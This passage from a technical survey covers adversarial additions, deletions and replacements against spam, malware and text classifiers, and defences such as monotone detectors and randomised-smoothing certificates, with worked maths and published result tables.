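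Random additions worked here, although they backfired on the spam filters, probably because every piece came from a harmless app and so even a random choice contained the equivalent of good words. The budget was also generous, and Herzog and colleagues describe it as a stress test. They calculated how each piece would affect the features without building and running all the altered apps.

### Adding to what other people wrote

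In reading comprehension, a model answers a question about a passage. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added a distractor sentence that resembled the question but did not change the correct answer. The original passage was kept because the answer had to stay in it. The average F1 score, which measures how well a model's answers overlap with the correct ones, fell from 75% to 36% across sixteen models. When the additions could be ungrammatical, the average for four of the models fell to 7%.

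Someone trying to mislead a model that predicts share prices from tweets can't edit other people's tweets but can post new ones. In *A Word is Worth a Thousand Dollars*, Xie and colleagues (2022) added a slightly reworded copy of an existing tweet, much like a retweet. This fooled three prediction models often enough to cause significant losses in a trading simulation. If each tweet counts as one token, this attacker can only Add, but they can choose every word of the new tweet.

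Search engines face the same kind of attacker, who can add a page to the collection but can't remove anyone else's. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tests whether copying a user's query into an irrelevant passage moves that passage to first place. It also adds unrelated sentences to relevant passages and to good chatbot responses, which reward models score during chatbot training. In this second test, any rise in the score counts as a successful attack, even if it wouldn't change a ranking.

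The study trains models to resist unrelated sentences by penalising them whenever the altered text $x'$ scores higher than the original $x$. The penalty has the form

$$\max(0,\; s(x') - s(x))^2,$$

where $s$ is the model's score. Training against word replacements did not protect well against injected text, so a model's resistance to one edit set may say little about its resistance to another.

### A score that never falls

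Suppose a spam filter counts the suspicious words, $a$, and the business words, $b$, in each message. It blocks the message if the score $2a - b$ is 3 or more. A second filter uses the same threshold but cannot have negative weights, so it ignores the business words and computes $2a$.

| Message | Suspicious words | Business words | Score 2a − b | Score 2a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 3 | 1 | 5, blocked | 6, blocked |
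| The same spam with three added words | 3 | 4 | 2, passes | 6, blocked |
| Genuine invoice | 3 | 12 | −6, passes | 6, blocked |

Adding three words gets the spam past the first filter, but no number of added words gets it past the second. However, the second filter also blocks the genuine invoice. Better training can't solve this, because adding eleven business words to the original spam gives it the same two counts as the invoice. Any filter that uses only these counts and blocks every padded version of the spam must block the invoice too.

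A model whose score can never fall when a feature increases is called monotone. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state the general argument. Write $P \preceq P'$ if the attacker's permitted changes can turn program $P$ into $P'$, let $\phi(P)$ be the program's list of features, and let $f$ be the detector's score. Suppose no permitted change can lower any feature and $f$ is monotone. Then

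$$P \preceq P' \;\Rightarrow\; \phi(P) \le \phi(P') \;\Rightarrow\; f(\phi(P)) \le f(\phi(P')).$$

A program that scores above the threshold therefore stays above it. This holds for any number of changes, so allowing the attacker more changes does not help them.

Gimenez and colleagues also argue the converse, that every robust detector is a monotone detector on suitably processed features. Their proof seems to assume too much, because they define a detector as robust if a flagged program stays flagged, but the proof requires that its score never falls. The converse does hold for the detector's yes-or-no decision, since a robust detector must flag everything an attacker can make, using permitted changes, from a program it flags.

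### What the guarantee costs

Incer and colleagues applied this idea to Windows malware in 2018, using boosted trees whose scores could only rise as features were added. According to Herzog and colleagues, the detection rate fell by about 13%, which Incer's team considered the tradeoff for security.

In the same year, Fleshman and colleagues trained neural networks and simpler models without negative weights. If every input and every weight is at least 0, an added feature can only push the score towards "malicious". Features typical of harmless programs get weights near 0, and they are used only during training, to help set the threshold. Against an attacker with full access, the evasion rate fell to almost 0% for malware and 0% for spam. Fleshman and colleagues expected the restriction to lower accuracy on most ordinary tasks.

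Restricting only the last layer of a network is not enough, even if that layer's inputs are never negative, because an added feature can still lower the values that earlier layers pass to it. When Herzog and colleagues restricted only the last layer, their strongest attack still succeeded every time. Fleshman and colleagues write that restricting the last layer is enough under this condition, but they describe applying the restriction to every layer in practice, which avoids the problem.

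The Android tests compare the loss in F1 across several kinds of model. F1 combines the share of malware the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 100. The attack figures are for an attacker with full access.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% | 0% |
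| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% | 0% |

MalSets is Herzog and colleagues' own detector. A small network $h$ turns each feature $s$ into a list of numbers, and the detector keeps only the largest value at each position $j$ of these lists. For an app with the set of features $S$, the score is

$$f(S) = c + \sum_j w_j \max_{s \in S} h_j(s), \qquad w_j \ge 0,$$

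where $c$ is a constant. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so only the final weights $w_j$ need to be restricted. The network $h$ can still use negative weights, which probably helps to explain why this design loses less accuracy than an ordinary network with the restriction on every layer.

MalSets also uses features that did not exist when it was trained. The other detectors in the table use a fixed list of 10,000 features, but 85% of the distinct features in the test period never appeared in the training year. Including all of them raised the monotone version's F1 from 35.0 to 38.4.

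More features help because a monotone detector can't flag a malicious app without also flagging every harmless app that has all the same features. This seems to have affected 32% of the malware when the detector used the fixed list, but only 3% when it used all the features.

Whether the guarantee is worth the loss in F1 depends on how many attackers there are and how they behave. With no attacks, the monotone restriction lowered MalSets' F1 by almost 10 points. In one test, the attacker altered every malicious app, and the altered apps became part of the monthly retraining data. The monotone version then had an F1 of 38.4, compared with 36.7 for the ordinary one. The gain rose to 8 points against attackers who kept adding code until the detector was confident enough in its wrong answer not to send the app to a human analyst.

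Retraining, the defence that Lowd and Meek recommended, explains much of the ordinary version's recovery. The attack succeeded on 96.5% of detected malware when the training data excluded the altered apps, but on about 25% when it included them. The attack still succeeded every time against the simple linear detector.

### When additions can still hide something

A monotone model gives no protection if an attacker can lower its features by adding something. The share of suspicious words is such a feature, because each added harmless word lowers it. Gimenez and colleagues compared two sets of features for Windows programs. The standard set has several thousand features, including shares of this kind. They chose the 40 features in the other set because an attacker would find them hard to reduce. They applied eight attacks to 200 malicious programs. The AUC columns give each detector's ROC AUC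 without an attack.

| Detector | Standard features: AUC | Still detected after attacks | Chosen features: AUC | Still detected after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.916 | 82.0% | 0.899 | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | 0.874 | 71.5% | 0.690 | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 0.975 | 75.0% | 0.923 | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 0.927 | 73.5% | 0.762 | 100% |

On the standard features, the monotone detectors were less accurate and no more robust. On the chosen features, both they and the ordinary neural network resisted every attack, and the ordinary network had a much higher AUC. In this test, the choice of features mattered more than monotonicity. However, the ordinary network has not been proven robust, and a stronger attack might get past it.

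Features based on neighbouring tokens have a similar weakness. If a filter looks for the phrase "win cash", an attacker can break it up by writing "win some cash". An attacker who can only Append can't do this, because adding tokens at the end doesn't separate existing neighbours. A monotone model can therefore safely use such phrases against Append but not against Add. But if the model reads only the most recent tokens, as some bank models do, even Append can push old evidence out of its input.

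The guarantee also disappears if the attacker can remove suspicious features. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and disguised code from their threat model, although both are possible on Android. Sometimes the defender can choose features that a replacement doesn't change. If an attacker swaps one function call for an equivalent one, the count of the first call falls but the combined count of both stays the same, so a monotone model can use that total.

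Gimenez and colleagues built a network that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. Its first layer is a linear function $L$. If an edit changes the features by $\delta$, training pushes $L$ towards $L(\delta) \ge 0$, where the edit lowers none of the combined features. The rest of the network is monotone. On the standard features, the full network had an AUC of 0.930 and detected 96.0% of the attacked programs. It can only allow for the kinds of edits in its training examples, so an attacker who uses a new kind of edit may still succeed.

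For some tasks, additions ought to lower the score. A loan model's risk score should fall when new evidence shows that a client has become more reliable, but a monotone score cannot fall when evidence is added. Search has the same problem in the opposite direction. An attacker wants a higher relevance score, so the equivalent guarantee would be that adding text never raises it. But a page that gains a useful answer should rank higher.

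The argument also applies only when the attacker wants to escape a particular class and that class has a fixed threshold. A news classifier usually chooses the topic with the highest score, so added words can raise the score for sport above the score for business without lowering the score for business. Fleshman and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in image classification by training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, but they report only some improvement in robustness.

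Monotonicity does not protect the training data either. Herzog and colleagues warn that an attacker could add malicious features to harmless apps, which might teach the detector to treat those features as normal.

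## Can a model be proved safe against some edits and not others?

Yes, and the monotone detectors described above are one example. No number of additions can get malware past them, but a single deletion might. Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier and gives a separate limit for each kind of edit. In the worked example below, the same model is provably safe against 21 deletions but only 6 additions or 5 replacements. On real text, the guarantees are often smaller and may cover only two or three changed words.

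### A vote among shortened copies

To smooth a classifier by deletion, the defender makes many copies of the input and deletes each token in each copy with probability $p$. An ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, labels every copy, and the most common label is the final answer. With $p = 0.9$, a typical copy of a 230-word email keeps about 23 words. A word that an attacker adds remains in only a tenth of the copies, so it can change at most a tenth of the votes.

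Let $m$ be the share of copies that get the winning label before an attack. The attack fails if that label still has more than half of the votes afterwards.

Suppose the attacker adds $k$ tokens. With probability $p^k$, a copy loses all of them, and what remains is a random copy of the original text. The original label wins a share $m$ of those copies. In the worst case it loses all the others, so its share after the attack is at least

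$$m\,p^k.$$

Suppose instead that the attacker deletes $k$ tokens. A copy of the original loses the same $k$ tokens with probability $p^k$, and is then a random copy of the attacked text. Copies of the attacked text therefore already made up a share $p^k$ of the original vote. Only $1 - m$ of the original votes went to other labels. Even if all of those came from these copies, the original label's share after the attack is at least

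$$1 - \frac{1-m}{p^k}.$$

Replacing $k$ tokens is the same as deleting them and then adding $k$ others. Putting the share that remains after the deletions into the formula for additions gives

$$p^k\left(1 - \frac{1-m}{p^k}\right) = m - 1 + p^k.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $m = 0.95$, six additions leave a share of at least $0.95 \times 0.9^6 \approx 0.505$, and a seventh could lower it to 0.454. The next table gives the largest number of edits for which a majority is still guaranteed, for three deletion rates and $m = 0.95$.

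| Attacker may use | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete only | 3 | 21 | 229 |
| Add only | 0 | 6 | 63 |
| Add and Delete | 0 | 6 | 63 |
| Replace only | 0 | 5 | 59 |
| Add, Delete and Replace | 0 | 5 | 59 |

These guarantees agree with a theorem by Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*. If the attacker makes $a$ additions, $d$ deletions and $s$ replacements, their lower bound on the share is

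$$p^{\,a-d}\left(m - 1 + p^{\,d+s}\right).$$

Each formula above comes from setting two of the three numbers to zero. The paper's results table counts edits from the attacked text back to the original, so the deletion row covers an attacker who adds, and the insertion row covers one who deletes.

The Replace operation limits the guarantee. If a defender can rule out Add and Delete but not Replace, the limit from this proof stays at 5. Ruling out only Replace raises it to 6, and ruling out both Add and Replace raises it much further.

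The difference between 21 and 6 comes from the evidence available for the proof. An attacker who deletes tokens does what the defender already does to every copy, so the original vote contains evidence about the result. The vote contains no evidence about a token that wasn't in the input, so the proof has to allow for a base classifier that gives the wrong answer whenever the new token is present. The difference therefore doesn't mean that real attackers find additions more than three times as effective as deletions.

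For the same reason, the limit is the same for an attacker who can only Append as for one who can add tokens anywhere. If the new token doesn't occur in the original, the worst-case classifier can recognise it at the end of the text as easily as in the middle. This proof would therefore give a bank no stronger guarantee for knowing that its clients can't insert payments into their history.

The formula can also set a separate limit for each operation. With $p = 0.9$ and $m = 0.95$, four additions and ten deletions together leave a share of at least 0.56, so the guarantee covers 14 edits when they are split this way. The limit in the table is only 6 when the attacker can divide the edits freely between the two operations.

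### The deletion rate sets a ceiling

Even if every copy of the original gets the right label, $k$ additions or replacements could lower the share to $p^k$. The number of edits that the defender can certify therefore can't exceed

$$\frac{\log(1/2)}{\log p},$$

which is 6.6 for $p = 0.9$ and 69.0 for $p = 0.99$. A better classifier can't raise this ceiling. Deletions have no such ceiling, since their limit keeps growing as $m$ approaches 1.

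Huang and colleagues applied the method to MalConv, a neural network that detects malware from the bytes of a program. They measured the certified radius, the largest number of edits covered by the certificate, for an attacker who can use all three operations. On one set of Windows programs, the median radius was 6 bytes when they deleted 90% of the bytes, 13 at 95%, 22 at 97% and 68 at 99%. Each median equals the ceiling for its deletion rate, rounded down. For at least half of the programs, then, the vote was so one-sided that only a higher deletion rate could have increased the radius.

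At a rate of 99.5%, the median radius was 137 bytes, and accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without smoothing. The model was correct and certified against 128 byte edits on 91% of the programs. For comparison, fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches for a widely used set of hand-written malware rules. But the median radius was only about 0.06% of the file size, and many attacks on malware detectors change far more than that.

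Programs are long enough to remain recognisable after losing 99% of their bytes, but most texts are too short for that. In 2024, Huang and colleagues extended the method from two classes to any number, as CERT-ED. They used it with RoBERTa, retraining the model on shortened texts at each deletion rate. The table gives accuracy without an attack and the median certified radius in words.

| Words deleted | News topics (38 words on average) | Film reviews (231 words) | Spam (228 words) |
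|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.8%, radius 0 | 94.3%, radius 0 | 98.2%, radius 0 |
| 80% | 93.3%, radius 2 | 89.6%, radius 1 | 97.8%, radius 3 |
| 90% | 91.7%, radius 3 | 88.3%, radius 2 | 97.8%, radius 6 |
| 95% | 87.8%, radius 3 | 85.6%, radius 3 | 97.8%, radius 10 |
| 99% | 25.1%, radius 0 | 68.0%, radius 6 | 84.2%, radius 25 |

At a 99% deletion rate, a typical copy of a news item contains no words, and the model does no better than guessing among four topics. Film reviews and emails have almost the same average length, but smoothing works much better for emails, probably because many words in a spam message indicate that it is spam. The verdict of a film review may depend on one adjective, which is missing from nine in ten copies at a 90% deletion rate.

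Payment records have a similar problem. The shortest records in the 2021 bank study average about 43 payments, so deleting 90% of them would leave about four. None of these papers tests payment records. The organisers of the bank competition averaged predictions over copies with missing payments, but they removed only a tenth of the payments, and at that rate the proof can't certify even one addition or replacement.

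A defender who needs to protect only one class can increase the radius without deleting more. Suppose a spam filter blocks a message if a fifth of the copies look like spam, instead of half. With $p = 0.9$ and $m = 0.95$, the limits for blocked messages rise to 14 additions, 26 deletions and 13 replacements. However, a legitimate email is then easier to block by mistake and harder to certify. Huang and colleagues used such thresholds to raise the median radius for malicious programs to as much as 582 bytes with no loss of accuracy.

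### A guarantee based on a sample

An exact vote would need every shortened copy, and a text of $n$ tokens has up to $2^n$ of them. In the text experiments, Huang and colleagues therefore used 1,000 random copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to estimate its share of the vote. They then replaced the estimate with a 95% confidence lower bound.

If 3,800 of the 4,000 copies get the winning label, the observed share is 0.95 but the lower bound is about 0.944. In the worked example, using the lower bound reduces the number of certified deletions from 21 to 20 and leaves the other limits unchanged. Each certificate has up to a 5% chance that its bound is too high.

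The certificate also applies to the exact vote, whereas a model in use has to estimate that vote from a sample. If six additions lowered the share to the guaranteed minimum of 0.505, a vote of 1,000 copies would give the wrong answer about 38% of the time by chance. Real attacks may not reach the minimum, but a defender who wants a reliable answer at the edge of the certified radius must either use many more copies or let the model abstain when the vote is close.

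### Why masks certify only replacements

The proof works only if the original and attacked texts share some possible copies. Any base classifier gives identical copies the same label. If the texts share no copies, the classifier could label every copy of one correctly and every copy of the other incorrectly.

Deletion can produce a common copy of two texts even when their lengths differ. For example, "a slow but lovely film" and "a slow but truly lovely film" can both become "slow film". The defender only has to delete words, because deleting an added word from the edited text, or a removed word from the original, makes the two texts match.

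RanMASK, which Jiehang Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, instead blanks out a fixed share of the words, so a masked copy is as long as the original text. Copies of the five-word review always have five tokens and copies of the six-word version always have six, so they never match. RanMASK can certify a text against replacements, which don't change its length, but the guarantee doesn't cover adding or deleting even one word.

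For replacements, the two methods are nearly equivalent. If RanMASK keeps 10 words out of 100, the probability that it hides five particular words is

$$\binom{95}{10} \bigg/ \binom{100}{10} \approx 0.584,$$

compared with $0.9^5 \approx 0.590$ for deletion at the same rate.

Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED with RanMASK on five data sets. When both removed 90% of the words, they had the same median radius on film reviews, spam and unreliable news. RanMASK's was one edit larger on short news items, and CERT-ED's was one edit larger on a set of real and satirical news. CERT-ED was more accurate by 0.2 to 1.4 points on the four sets of longer texts and less accurate by 0.7 points on the short news items. Masks preserve the length of a text and the position of each word, which may help RanMASK on the short news items, where only four words are left.

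The defender therefore lost very little by covering additions and deletions as well as replacements. This matches the theory, in which the limit for all three operations together is the same as for Replace alone.

### Attacks on the certified models

A certificate sets a minimum for a model's robustness, and the model may resist many attacks that the certificate doesn't cover. Huang and colleagues also ran five published attacks on 1,000 texts from each data set. The table gives accuracy on AG News after each attack, with 90% of the words deleted or masked.

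| Attack | Main edits | Unprotected | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | Replace, Add and Merge | 29.5% | 77.3% | 67.9% |
| BAE, inserting words | Add | 58.5% | 79.6% | 78.1% |
| BERT-Attack | Replace | 29.0% | 45.1% | 54.4% |
| TextFooler | Replace | 22.1% | 48.5% | 56.1% |
| DeepWordBug | misspellings | 43.5% | 47.7% | 56.9% |

The results are almost the opposite of what one would expect from the certificates. RanMASK, which has no guarantee against additions, did better than CERT-ED against attacks that add words, while CERT-ED did better against attacks that only replace or misspell them.

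The time limit is probably part of the reason. Each attack had ten minutes per text, and CERT-ED processes queries about three times as fast as RanMASK because its copies are shorter. CLARE averaged 8,891 queries against CERT-ED and 4,253 against RanMASK, so it had more chances to find a successful edit against CERT-ED. The time limit also makes some other results meaningless. On the satirical news, CLARE ran out of time on every text against both smoothed models, and each timeout counted as a failed attack.

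Neither model is safe against edits beyond the certified radius. TextFooler still reduced CERT-ED's accuracy on news from about 92% to 56%. In 2025 tests on film reviews, Huang and colleagues compared a smoothed model with one trained using FreeLB, a method that adds small disturbances to the word embeddings during training. BERT-Attack lowered the FreeLB model's accuracy from 94.0% to 6.0% and the smoothed model's from 86.5% to 57.5%. Smoothing offered more consistent protection across attacks, but the FreeLB model did slightly better against CLARE, with 73.5% compared with 66.5%.

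### Deleting more from longer texts

A fixed deletion rate treats all texts alike, even though a 1,000-word email can lose a larger share of its words than a 50-word one and still be easy to classify. AdaptDel, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, sets the rate for a text $x$ to

$$p(x) = \max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{|x|}\right),$$

where $|x|$ is the number of words. Once a text is long enough, the average copy contains $k$ words, however long the original is. With the settings for the spam data, $k = 23$ and $p_{\min} = 0.9$. A 1,000-word email keeps about 23 words, where a fixed rate would leave about 100.

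The simple proof above no longer works, because adding or deleting a word changes the text's length and therefore the deletion rate. The original and attacked texts can still produce some of the same copies, but with different probabilities. The team assumed that the correct votes fall on whichever shared copies help the defender least, given $m$. They then checked every combination of additions, deletions and replacements at each radius. They didn't need to check every possible text, because the result depends only on the texts' lengths and on how many words they share in order.

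A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep for each group. The tests covered Yelp reviews rated one to five stars, IMDB film reviews, spam and unreliable news. On Yelp, the median text had no certificate even with the new methods, and smoothing reduced accuracy from 69% to about 57%.

The headline result is an increase of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median number of texts that a certificate covers. This sounds like far more protection than it is. For a text of $n$ words and a vocabulary of $q$, the number of texts within $r$ replacements is roughly

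$$\frac{(nq)^r}{r!},$$

so raising the radius from $r - 1$ to $r$ multiplies the number by about $nq/r$. For a 228-word email and RoBERTa's vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, the seventh edit multiplies it by about 1.6 million and the eleventh by about 1 million. Thirty orders of magnitude therefore correspond to only about five more edits.

Only AdaptDel+ achieved such an increase, and only on the spam and unreliable-news data. A comparison with the 2024 results for a higher fixed deletion rate shows that much of the increase came from deleting more words overall. The last two columns give the median number of covered texts as a power of ten.

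| Method | Spam: accuracy | News: accuracy | Spam: covered texts | News: covered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-ED, 90% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 38.7 | 37.7 |
| CERT-ED, 95% | 97.8% | 96.1% | 67.0 | 61.4 |
| AdaptDel, at least 90% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 38.8 | 38.9 |
| AdaptDel, at least 95% | 97.7% | 96.2% | 69.8 | 65.7 |
| AdaptDel+ | 96.9% | 95.1% | 72.7 | 66.9 |

Simply raising CERT-ED's deletion rate from 90% to 95% increased the median number of covered texts on spam by 28 orders of magnitude, with no loss of accuracy. Compared with that setting, AdaptDel+ gained about six orders of magnitude, or roughly one edit, and lost almost a percentage point of accuracy. The benefit of adapting the rate to text length is clearer for long texts than at the median. With a minimum rate of 90%, AdaptDel's mean radius on spam was 6.3 edits, compared with 5.0 for CERT-ED, though the median number of covered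 texts hardly changed.

### Certificates for narrower threat models

The certificates above cover every possible word in every position. Most real attackers want to keep the meaning of a text, so a guarantee limited to edits that preserve meaning might be more useful if it covered a larger number of them.

Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020 to write the threat model as a list of operations, each with its own limit. For example, a defender might certify a model against up to two deleted words and one synonym replacement. Such a list fits better than a single radius when an attacker can make some kinds of edits more freely than others, but the proof is hard to compute. Huang and colleagues write that a method by Zhang and colleagues certifies models against such lists, including insertions and deletions, but is practical only for small sets of rules and works only for LSTMs.

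Text-CRS, from 2024, has separate certificates for substituting, reordering, inserting and deleting words. It represents an edit as a change in word order plus a shift in the embeddings, and limits the size of the shift. The guarantee may therefore cover replacing a word with one that has a similar embedding, but not replacing it with an arbitrary word. Huang and colleagues report that, for texts of more than two words, its certificates don't cover even one arbitrary edit. This is a reason for caution when comparing radii between the two methods, but the certificates can still be useful for the narrower set of changes Text-CRS targets.

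*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method that covers replacements in the input to large language models. It first uses a language model to reduce the input to its most important words. It then makes copies with some of those words replaced by similar ones, groups the copies by meaning, and counts votes only from the largest group. The researchers tested the method on ChatGPT-3.5, which they could query but not retrain. The table gives the average number of certified replacements. SelfDenoise is an earlier method that asks a language model to fill in masked words.

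| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | News topics (AG News) | Maths problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The improvement over SelfDenoise is less than half an edit on each task. Wang and colleagues also report that their method took about a seventh of the time, mainly because it looks up synonyms instead of getting them from a language model.

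These certificates may not protect the text an attacker edits. They apply to the reduced text, and an edit to the full input might change which words the language model keeps. The proof also assumes that two texts give identical copies whenever the defender hides all the words that differ. This holds if the filler depends only on the visible words, but CluCERT appears to choose synonyms of the hidden ones. If an attacker has replaced "thoughtful" with "polite", the defender may fill the gap with a synonym of "polite", and the copies would no longer match.

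### The price of a certificate, and what it covers

Certification takes many model calls. With 5,000 copies per text, CERT-ED took 2.6 to 4.8 seconds per text on one data-centre graphics card, and RanMASK took 9 to 15. Huang and colleagues reduced this to about 2 seconds with AdaptDel+, which deletes a larger share of longer texts and so leaves shorter copies to classify. Two seconds may be acceptable for a loan application but not for every message in a large email service. Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who built the Charmer attack, also developed an edit-distance certificate that needs no smoothing, but it works only for convolutional networks and gives much weaker guarantees.

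The number of edits also doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Huang and colleagues point out that if changing one word reverses a sentence's sentiment, a model with a certified radius of one at that sentence must give both versions the same label, so at least one label is wrong. A larger radius can therefore be a flaw in such a task. The problem is smaller for spam or malware, where a few edits seldom change the correct class.

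A certificate also doesn't account for how much each edit costs. In a bank's transaction data, adding a €2 coffee and adding a €2,000 holiday each count as one edit. A client with €100 to spend could add 50 coffees, far more than the 6 additions certified in the example with a deletion rate of 90%. A spending limit also limits the number of edits only if every purchase has a minimum price. The maximum number of edits is then the budget divided by that price.
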